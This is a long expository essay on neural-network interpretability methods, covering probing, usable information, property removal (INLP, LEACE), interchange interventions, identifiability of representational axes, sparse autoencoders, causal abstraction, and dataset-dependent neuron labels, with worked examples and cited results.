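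They then probed all the networks for the property on sentences in which it varied. For one architecture, the tense probe scored 82.79% when training had held tense constant and 82.93% when it had not. Guessing would score 50%. The two scores were similarly close for the other architectures and properties. The automatic labels used to select sentences by tense agreed with those of the usual benchmark only 89% of the time, which probably let some variation into the training data, but not enough to explain such close results.

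Much of the information about tense came from a different training task. The networks started with GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same architecture on the full dataset with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. So a label such as "past tense" may reflect an earlier stage of training that the researcher did not consider. But even with random starting vectors, accuracy was about the same whether tense had varied in training (63.75%) or not (63.07%).

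They also built an artificial task free of such complications. A network read two strings of letters and judged whether both began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well when the network's representation was small. A network with a large enough representation apparently keeps irrelevant information if training does not push it to discard that information.

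### A limit on the reader

If a stronger probe can find more, one might want to use the strongest possible probe and treat whatever it finds as encoded. Pimentel and colleagues showed that this makes the concept of encoding trivial. Their argument has three steps:

1. A contextual language model gives different vectors to different sentences, so in principle one can work back from the vectors to the sentence.
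2. Processing a sentence can't add information about any property T of it, and neither can working back from the vectors.
3. So the vectors contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does: I(T; vectors) = I(T; sentence).

In 2020 the first step was an assumption, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved it for standard transformers that generate text. With smooth activation functions and randomly chosen starting weights, two different prompts have zero probability of giving the same final-token vector, and this remains true after any finite amount of ordinary training. The paper also found no collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. Its recovery algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error, in about 28 seconds on average.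 *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining problem as computing the text efficiently, since the states already determine it.

If a layer "encodes" whatever some decoder can recover from it, however complex the decoder, then every layer of GPT-2 encodes whether the fifth word of the prompt has a prime number of letters. The same could be true of a single dimension, since one number with enough decimal places can store a whole sentence. A label would then apply to almost every layer and dimension, and two layers could never differ in what they encode.

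In practice, researchers have limited probes and data. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information about part of speech than fastText's, because they identify the word. Yet the estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The information must have been in BERT's vectors, but the probes could not learn to extract it from the available examples.

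Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the limit into the definition of information. They start with a class V of allowed readers, for example all linear ones. Each reader f takes an input x and gives a probability for every value y of the property. The uncertainty that remains for this class is

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f\[x\](y) that any f in V can reach

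and the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average that readers in V can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it is the variance explained by a linear regression.

Suppose a representation consists of two independent coin flips, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is heads. The flips determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a logistic regression can do no better than predict a probability of 50% for every input, so the usable information for that class of models is 0. A probe with a small hidden layer could recover the whole bit. Xu and colleagues give the more practical example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't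 decrypt it. Decryption can add usable information, but not mutual information. The layers of a network can do the same when they turn pixels into something a linear classifier can use.

The definition also distinguishes what z₂ provides alone from what it adds to z₁ in the heartbeat example. For linear readers, z₂ alone has 0 units of usable information about s, z₁ alone has 0.5, and the two together have 1. So z₂ adds 0.5 given z₁, which is what the refitted readout lost without z₂. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares representations using a conditional measure of this kind, which captures what one variable adds to another.

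The network's own components read its representations, which is the best reply to a sceptic who says that what a dimension encodes depends on the probe a researcher chooses. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe should have exactly the same form as the part of the network that receives the representation. They tested this with attention heads, the components that set how much each word's vector draws on each other word's. Their probe was an attention head with newly trained weights, which they used to recover a sentence's syntax tree, the diagram of which words depend on which. They estimated that an English sentence contains, on average, 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe could extract 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. It could extract 82% from RoBERTa and 89% from ALBERT, two related models.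 It could not extract a comparable amount from an untrained model with BERT's architecture, so training made the information accessible.

This gives a limit that was not chosen to suit a hypothesis and that stays the same whatever task the frozen network performs. However, attention heads and MLP blocks read the same residual stream in different ways, so there is no unique limit for each vector. The limit also covers only what a head could extract. When the researchers used the weights of BERT's actual heads, none produced attention that closely resembled syntax trees, though several heads might do so together. Under a consumer-based theory of content, these actual heads matter, and the 28 bits are only an upper limit on what they extract.

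The reply is harder to use for brains, where we mostly don't know what reads the activity. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, see no reason to assume that higher brain areas use linear decoders just because experimenters do. They also describe recordings from head-direction cells in mice, where the activity lies on a twisted ring and the position on the ring gives the direction of the head. One variable describes position on the ring, but the ring bends through many dimensions of the activity, so no single straight axis can be labeled "head direction".

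### Removing a property

One way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove that property from its representations and see whether its predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated these steps on what was left until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common class. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

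They added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, to check that the loss is not just due to deleting that many. The second gives the correct value of the property back to the model and retrains the prediction layer. If performance recovers, the loss probably came from removing the property itself.

Before anything was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The task was easy because the input included the word to be predicted.

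| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

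Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did no harm. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to probe for, and removing them did the most damage. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that a property can be easy to read from a network that doesn't use it at that point.

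The size of the other effects is less trustworthy. The more directions INLP removed, the greater the damage, throughout the table, and removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves very little information of any kind. When the researchers restored the information about grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information too.

This happens in the heartbeat example if s is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first classifier finds s with the weights (1, −1), and INLP deletes that direction. The remaining component is proportional to z₁ + z₂ = s + 2d, which is still correlated with s. A second classifier therefore beats chance, and INLP deletes that direction too, leaving nothing of the representation. A task that needed only d would now fail, and a researcher might conclude that it had relied on s.

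Two newer methods avoid this. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average vectors of the classes. Here that direction is (1, 0), so the method removes z₁ and leaves d intact in z₂. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property while changing the vectors as little as possible. Here it computes s as z₁ − z₂ and subtracts it from z₁, which leaves (d, d).

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. Removing grammatical relations with INLP cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions cut it further, to 4.7%. Random removal also lowered accuracy more than INLP did for fine parts of speech. By the method's own standard, the INLP results were therefore no evidence that BERT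 used either property. Mean projection needed only 41 directions to remove grammatical relations and left accuracy at 79.5%, while LEACE left it at 86.8%. Removing random directions on that scale had almost no effect. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but the estimated drop in accuracy from removing them is 15 or 7 points instead of 85.

The loss in accuracy also varies widely around its average. With mean projection, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 68 points for determiners such as "the" but not at all for verbs. The loss also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase-end information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, whereas it had caused no loss when the word was visible. These figures measure how much different predictions depend on a property, and they don't imply that the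 vectors encode a different property for verbs or for hidden words.

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the removed property, but the network's later layers are nonlinear and might still recover it. If removal has little effect on the task, the network may not need the property, or it may still be able to recover it.

### Swapping values

Deleting a property puts the network in an unusual state. A less disruptive test replaces the property's value with one from another input. Researchers run the network on both inputs, take the part of the second input's vector that lies along a chosen direction or group of directions (a subspace), and substitute it for the same part of the first input's vector. If the subspace encodes the property, the output should change to reflect the new value, and nothing else should change.

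Huang and colleagues (2024) turned both requirements into scores in *RAVEL*, a benchmark built from facts about cities, people and other entities. Suppose we replace a subspace of the vector for "Paris" with the same subspace from the vector for "Tokyo". If the label "continent" is right, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The Cause score measures how often the intended answer changes as it should, and the Isolate score measures how often the other answers stay the same. In tests on Llama 2 7B, the best method searched for subspaces that met both requirements, and it beat methods limited to single neurons.

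Testing for both goals catches mistakes that a probe would miss. In the heartbeat example, swapping z₁ would carry over both s and d from the other input, and the change in d would show up only in the Isolate score. The two scores still need to be read separately, because an edit that does nothing scores 0% on Cause and 100% on Isolate, which averages to 50%. The Isolate score also covers only the attributes that are tested, so a subspace that separates continent from language may still mix continent with climate.

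Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a more worrying problem, which they described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A swap can have exactly the intended effect even though the network doesn't use the chosen direction to carry the property. Consider a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs x again:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output doesn't depend on h₁. It would respond strongly to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so in practice only h₃ affects the output. Suppose we edit the vector for an input of 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃, by replacing its value along v with the value for an input of 5. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the original vector (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried x. But the information about x came from h₁, and the edit used it to activate h₂, a route that the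 network never uses by itself.

An Isolate score would not catch this, because there is no other attribute to disturb. Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and checking whether the effect of the swap survives. In this network that leaves only h₂, which is the same for every input, so the swap does nothing. They found such effects in GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying which person in a sentence should receive something, and in the larger GPT-2 XL on recalling facts. They also found a subspace that passed their checks, so they don't claim that all such edits mislead.

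Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The heartbeat example suggests that an edit can legitimately use a component that later layers ignore. Suppose that the later layers read only z₁, and we want to change s without changing d. Swapping along (1, −1)/√2 moves the s part of z₁ halfway to its new value and leaves the d part unchanged. If we drop z₂ because nothing reads it, we have to swap the whole of z₁, which changes d too. So the ignored dimension helps to isolate s. The three-neuron network is different because the edit gives h₂ a value that no input produces. Checking whether edited vectors resemble naturally occurring ones would separate these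 two cases, although in a large network it is hard to know what counts as natural. Both sides can agree that a successful swap is not enough to establish a label.

### Which units a task needs

Ablating one unit at a time can miss redundant units, because removing one does no harm while the other remains. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers every combination of units. It uses a small network that receives an animal and a type of question and lists the relevant features. Given "elephant" and "category", the network should answer that an elephant is an animal. It handles 350 animals and 36 types of question, which the paper calls tasks. A layer of 24 units represents the current task, and each unit can be kept or removed, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible ablations.

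For each task t and each pattern of ablation m, they measured the network's accuracy p and converted it to odds, p/(1 − p). The probability of a pattern is its share of the total odds:

P(m | t, correct) = odds(m, t) / sum of the odds over all patterns

Patterns that preserve performance get high probabilities. If a unit is on in nearly all the successful patterns, the task relies on it. If it is off in nearly all of them, it interferes with the task, and if it is on in about half, it makes no difference. A unit's importance is defined as 1 − H, where H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the unit is on. A unit that is on with probability 0.95 has an importance of about 0.71, and a probability of 0.5 gives an importance of 0.

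A unit's importance had a correlation of 0.66 with how active it was during the task, and many highly active units had low importance. Labelling units by activity alone would therefore give prominent roles to many that weren't needed for the task. But importance doesn't show what a unit encodes. In the heartbeat example, the readout for s fails without z₂, so this method would rate z₂ as essential even though it carries no information about s.

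Nam and colleagues also measured how well one could guess the task from the units the network needed to succeed. Knowing whether a single unit was on reduced the uncertainty about the task by only about 4%, while knowing the whole pattern reduced it by 83%. So most units contribute to several tasks, and very few to only one. They call this polysemanticity with respect to tasks. It differs from the usual kind because a unit could represent a single feature, such as size, and still be useful for many types of question about animals.

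The exact calculation took nearly 100 GPU-hours for these 24 units, and each additional unit doubles the number of patterns. A second network, trained to propose good patterns, approximated the exact distribution with small but detectable errors, using about 1% of the computation. Nam and colleagues have tested the method only on this architecture, which has a separate layer for the task. A language model has no such layer, and its prompt mixes the task with everything else.

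## Whether training determines the axes

It makes sense to label the dimensions of a representation only if there is a fact about which dimensions it has. If the rest of the network reads a layer linearly, the network's behaviour can't establish such a fact. Suppose the layer outputs a vector h and the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. Take any invertible matrix A, and build a second network that outputs Ah and multiplies it by WA⁻¹. The result is

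(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

so the two networks give the same output for every input, although their coordinates differ.

For example, let h have two coordinates: a is 1 for animals and −1 for other things, and s is 1 for large things and −1 for small ones. A 45-degree rotation turns them into

u = (a + s)/√2

v = (s − a)/√2

| Object | a | s | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| Mouse | 1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |
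| Bus | −1 | 1 | 0 | √2 |
| Teacup | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

Someone who sorted inputs by u would find large animals at one end and small objects at the other, and would not think of the labels "animal" and "size". A later layer can still compute a as (u − v)/√2.

The "animal" direction still exists after the rotation, and its label is still true. But the rotation calls into question whether that direction is one of the representation's own dimensions in a way that u is not. If A also skews the space, angles change, so we can't even determine from behaviour whether "animal" and "size" are at right angles.

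Methods that find axes from similarity data have the same problem, because rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged. The 70 axes that Mahner and colleagues found for VGG-16 therefore depend on their requirement that the vectors' coordinates be non-negative and mostly zero.

Neuroscientists often use dimensionality reduction to find axes in recordings of brain activity. Goddard, Klein and colleagues discuss how to interpret these axes in *Interpreting the dimensions of neural feature representations revealed by dimensionality reduction*. A common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. When a and s vary equally, PCA does not single out any rotation if they are uncorrelated, but it returns exactly u and v if they have even a slight positive correlation.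 An experimenter could cause this correlation by showing more pictures of elephants and teacups than of mice and buses, without changing how the brain responds to each picture.

### What breaks the symmetry

The argument assumes that the second network can produce Ah in the first place. In a layer with a ReLU, h = ReLU(z), where z is the layer's vector before the nonlinear step. For a single neuron in the same kind of layer to compute the rotated coordinate u, there would have to be weights p and q such that

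ReLU(pz₁ + qz₂) = (ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂))/√2

for all values of z₁ and z₂. When z = (1, −1), the right side is 1/√2, so p − q must be 1/√2. When z = (−1, 1), the right side is again 1/√2, so q − p must be 1/√2 as well, which is impossible. Adding an offset doesn't help, because it would have to be positive to satisfy both equations, and then the left side would not be zero at z = (0, 0).

More generally, a ReLU neuron switches on at one boundary, while a weighted sum of several neurons has several boundaries. Each row of A can therefore contain only one non-zero number, which must be positive because a ReLU never gives a negative output. The only changes left are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive numbers, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) when c is positive. So one can tell AlexNet's original units from the rotated ones in Bau and colleagues' test by the architecture, but not by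 the outputs. Neurons that are on for every input are an exception. ReLU does nothing to them, so one can mix them as freely as in a linear layer.

These axes matter to the computation, but they may not match the concepts people would use to describe it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a small network for comparing two pairs of items. It should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Its first layer includes the neurons

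H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

We could label the two neurons "x₁ is larger" and "x₂ is larger". But the natural description of the algorithm uses the concept "x₁ and x₂ are the same", which holds when both neurons are zero. A zero in one neuron isn't enough to establish this, since H₁ is also zero when x₂ is larger.

They designed that network by hand. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they could match the steps of the algorithm to separate sets of neurons only after rotating a layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea that networks store information along their neurons the privileged bases hypothesis, and describes most of the evidence for it as indirect, such as unusually large activations in single neurons. The ReLU argument shows that a layer has special axes, but whether training puts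 concepts on them is an empirical question.

### Recovering factors from data

Perhaps the data determine the axes instead. Suppose independent factors s₁, s₂, …, such as an object's size and colour, produce each observation x through an unknown function, x = f(s). A method given only the observations might be able to recover the factors.

If f is linear, whether training determines the axes depends on how the factors are distributed. With normally distributed (Gaussian) factors, a rotation makes no observable difference, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. The joint density of two such factors with variance 1 is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from zero, and rotation does not change that distance. Other distributions can make the axes identifiable. If the elephant,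 mouse, bus and teacup are equally common, u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because v must be 0 whenever u is √2. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for independent axes, would therefore return a and s, up to order, sign and scale, rather than u and v.

If f can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one restricts the functions that could have mixed the factors. To see why, let x₁ be a person's height and x₂ their weight, and define

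g(x₁, x₂) = P(weight ≤ x₂ | height = x₁)

Weight-for-height is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. We could therefore describe everyone by height and weight-for-height. But we could equally use weight and height-for-weight, and independence gives no reason to prefer either description.

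Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result. A representation is disentangled, roughly, if changing one underlying factor changes only one dimension. Let z be a vector of two or more independent factors with density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). The theorem says that there are infinitely many invertible functions r such that

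r(z) has the same distribution as z, and

∂rᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j

A function r can turn the factors z into new factors that each depend on all the old ones but have exactly the same statistics. One can build r by converting each factor into a Gaussian variable while preserving the order of its values, rotating the result so that all the variables mix, and converting back. If z could have produced the images, so could r(z). A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to r(z), and one cannot tell from the images which set of factors is the real one.

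Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven sets of simple images with known factors. These networks compress an image into ten numbers and reconstruct it from them. The researchers compared six training objectives meant to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and its strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

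Choosing a good network without already knowing the factors was also hard, because reconstruction error and similar scores didn't reliably identify one. When Locatello and colleagues reused the best settings from one run with a new seed on the same dataset, the resulting network did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time, but this fell to 59.3% on a different dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that a network can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

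The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and real data may have structure that makes some axes easier to find. Locatello and colleagues accept this. They argue that both the method and the data must favour the right answer, and that researchers should therefore state their assumptions.

### What makes the axes identifiable again

One such assumption is that the factors behave differently at different times or under different conditions. Suppose that a and s are independent Gaussian variables and that we observe them in two periods. In the first, both have a variance of 1, so u and v are independent too and nothing favours the original axes. In the second, the variance of a rises to 4. The covariance of u and v is

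Cov(u, v) = (Var(s) − Var(a))/2

which is 0 in the first period and −1.5 in the second. Only a and s are uncorrelated in both periods (up to order, sign and scale), so the change between periods determines the axes.

In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka, in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used changes over time to give the first general proof of identifiability for nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended the approach to any extra observed variable e, such as a time or a class label. The factors must be independent once e is known:

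log p(s | e) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, e)

The factors' distributions must also vary enough with e. One then trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and e from pairs in which e has been shuffled. With enough data, the features it learns let one recover each factor separately, up to order and an invertible change of scale. The recovered "size" might be the logarithm of size, which would still deserve the label, but it would not be mixed with "animal". *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that these proofs assume unlimited data and do not establish how much is enough.

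Another approach uses the fact that different tasks depend on different factors. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, consider observations o = f(s) and tasks g = t(s), where each task depends on only some of the factors. For instance, planning a drive depends on the positions of other cars but not on their colours. They make four main assumptions:

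1. The function f is smooth and invertible.
2. The learned model reproduces the observations exactly.
3. The effect of the relevant factors on each task varies enough from one situation to another. (Formally, the gradients of the task at different points are linearly independent and span those factors.)
4. No link between a task and a factor disappears through cancellation when one translates from the true factors to the learned ones.

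These assumptions guarantee only that the learned model links each task to at least as many dimensions as there are relevant factors. Some of the extra dimensions may be irrelevant, and relevant factors may be mixed with irrelevant ones. Zheng and colleagues then add a sparsity condition: the learned model has no more links between tasks and dimensions than the true one does. With this condition, the dimensions that the model links to task k satisfy

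ŝₖ = rₖ(sₖ)

where sₖ is the group of factors that are really relevant to the task and rₖ is invertible. Nothing irrelevant gets in, and nothing relevant is lost.

The theorem guarantees that the learned dimensions capture the relevant factors as a group, but not necessarily that each dimension matches one factor. Suppose a task depends on "animal" and "size" but not on "colour". The learned dimensions will exclude colour, but they could still be the mixtures u and v. If another task depends on size alone, one dimension must represent size alone. The other could still mix animal and size unless there is also a task that depends only on animal. The set of training tasks can therefore help determine the axes, and in this sense a dimension's meaning depends on the task. Once training has determined the axes, using the network for a different job doesn't change them.

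In practice, nobody knows the true number of links, so Zheng and colleagues used a penalty that favours fewer of them. In simulations, the penalty separated relevant from irrelevant factors. They also tried it on generated pictures of cats, with tasks such as "wearing a hat". Without the penalty, editing the dimensions for a task also changed irrelevant properties such as colour. Ordinary language model training includes no such penalty, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the axes of a typical model.

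Sparse autoencoders penalise total activation, which can also favour particular axes. Suppose that h is (1, 0) for small animals, (0, 1) for large objects and (1, 1) for large animals, which make up a share p of the inputs. If an SAE has only two latents, with directions of length 1, then the cheapest perfect reconstruction uses the original axes, "animal" and "large". The average total activation is (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p. But suppose the SAE has a third latent, with the direction (1, 1)/√2, and computes

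f₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

f₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

f₃ = ReLU(√2(h₁ + h₂ − 1))

The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average total activation falls to (1 − p) + √2p, or about 1 + 0.41p. The SAE therefore benefits from a latent for "large animal" whenever large animals occur at all. As a result, f₁, which one might label "animal", no longer responds to elephants. Whether an SAE recovers the true factors thus depends on how many latents it has and how often the factors occur together. (In practice, SAEs trained on the same activations can also differ from run to run.)

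For some concepts, there may be no single set of axes to recover. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discusses features that span several dimensions, such as a representation of the days of the week in which midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Each direction within such a feature can have a fixed meaning, but none of the infinitely many directions is privileged. A direction could then be correctly labeled "Tuesday" without being one of the network's basic dimensions.

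### Reading an algorithm into a network

Interventions test what a network does with a direction. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "x₁ and x₂ are the same", and look for those variables inside the network. They choose an invertible map φ, replace the coordinates of φ(h) that are supposed to hold a variable with their values from another input, and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. The score is the share of replacements after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The method tests groups of neurons if φ leaves h unchanged and directions if φ is a rotation, but φ can also be nonlinear.

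Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, one can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, as long as:

1. the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
2. no two inputs give the same vector at any layer;
3. at every layer, some vector leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
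5. the network solves the task.

The map can do this because each input has its own vector. In effect, φ can identify the input that produced h, calculate the algorithm's variable for it, and store the answer in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can look up a vector that leads to the required output. The algorithm is then in the map rather than the network. Pimentel and colleagues found the same problem with unlimited probes, and interventions don't remove it.

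Sutter and colleagues also tested trained maps. When the task was to compare two pairs, matching the algorithm to neurons generally worked worst. Rotations worked well in the early layers of a small network but much less well in the third, while nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in all three. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%. They also tested Pythia language models of various sizes on identifying who in a sentence should receive something. Nonlinear maps scored almost 100% even when the models had random weights, so such a score can't show that a model has learned the algorithm.

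Rotations were more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their scores rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues are therefore inclined to favour linear representations, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. They recommend restricting φ to linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade off the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to do so.

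Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated map, because the map lets us control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every such claim explains much. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because they use a general algorithm for sameness, they should also be able to compare arrows. Likewise, a good explanation of a network should predict what it does with new inputs. The nonlinear maps can fail this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its score was low. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and sets of tasks. If so, the axes we should use depend partly on what we want to explain, but how well those axes predict new cases does not.

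Even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron g to a language model, with a value of −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. Nothing reads this neuron. Suppose that another coordinate, n, makes the model choose "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. For the subject "man", (g, n) is (−1, −1), and for "woman" it is (1, −1). Now take the linear map

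φ(g, n) = (g, n − 2g)

and copy its first coordinate from "woman" to "man". The map turns (−1, −1) into (−1, 1), the swap changes this to (1, 1), and φ⁻¹ gives (1, 3). The model now chooses "are", as if it used gender to decide whether a verb is plural.

This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, but it can be harder to detect. In their example, the swap activated a neuron that was otherwise always zero. Here, n could easily be 3 for an ordinary plural subject, so the edited vector may not look unusual.

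Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Earlier work using rotations had not found a variable for carrying the one. With a slightly more flexible linear map, they found a pair of dimensions that seemed to contain it, since swapping values in them changed the tens digit as expected. But removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The model apparently didn't need them, although other parts of the network might have compensated.

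The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Repeating the analysis for subject-verb agreement, which a model really does perform, showed that the two directions could be aligned. So before naming an axis, it is worth checking that the direction in which inputs differ also affects the output.

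## Labels read from the inputs that activate a dimension

People usually choose a dimension's label by looking at the inputs that give it its highest values. In a frozen network, the rule that turns an input into a value is fixed, so a new dataset doesn't change what the dimension responds to. It can still change which inputs have the highest values, and therefore the label.

### One coordinate of BERT, three labels

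Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this happens often. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. Every input to BERT starts with a special token, whose final vector of 768 numbers often serves as a summary of the sentence. The researchers examined single coordinates of this vector.

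For coordinate 221, the top Quora questions included several about what a song means, with examples by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top question-answering passages included sentences that start with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from the novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have little reason to doubt the label it suggested.

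To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at each set of ten top sentences and noted any pattern they saw. They did the same for the top ten sentences for random directions and for sets of ten random sentences. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
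| Top ten for a single coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern far more often when the sentences came from the top of a list, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and a coordinate showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

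Random directions did as well as coordinates in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, whereas rotating the units of AlexNet had left 80% of the concepts that had a detector without one. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. AlexNet's layer has special axes because of its ReLU. Bolukbasi and colleagues call their coordinates neurons, but these are entries in the output vector of BERT's last layer, not hidden units inside an MLP block. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence about those hidden units.

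### Why the patterns change

Each dataset covers only a small part of the language. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy, from the vectors alone, which of the four sources a sentence came from. To see how this affects labels, suppose that a dimension's value is

h = 2q + d

where q is the number of quoted titles in a sentence and d is the number of dates. If the Quora questions contain titles but no dates, their top sentences suggest the label "titles". If the Wikipedia passages contain dates but no quoted titles, theirs suggest "dates". The formula is the same throughout, and each label describes half of it.

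Combining the datasets doesn't necessarily help. If some Quora questions contain two titles and no passage contains more than three dates, the highest values all come from Quora and the dates no longer appear at the top of the list. This could easily happen with BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten values from pairs of datasets and found that the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, the top ten for the combined data would come entirely from one dataset.

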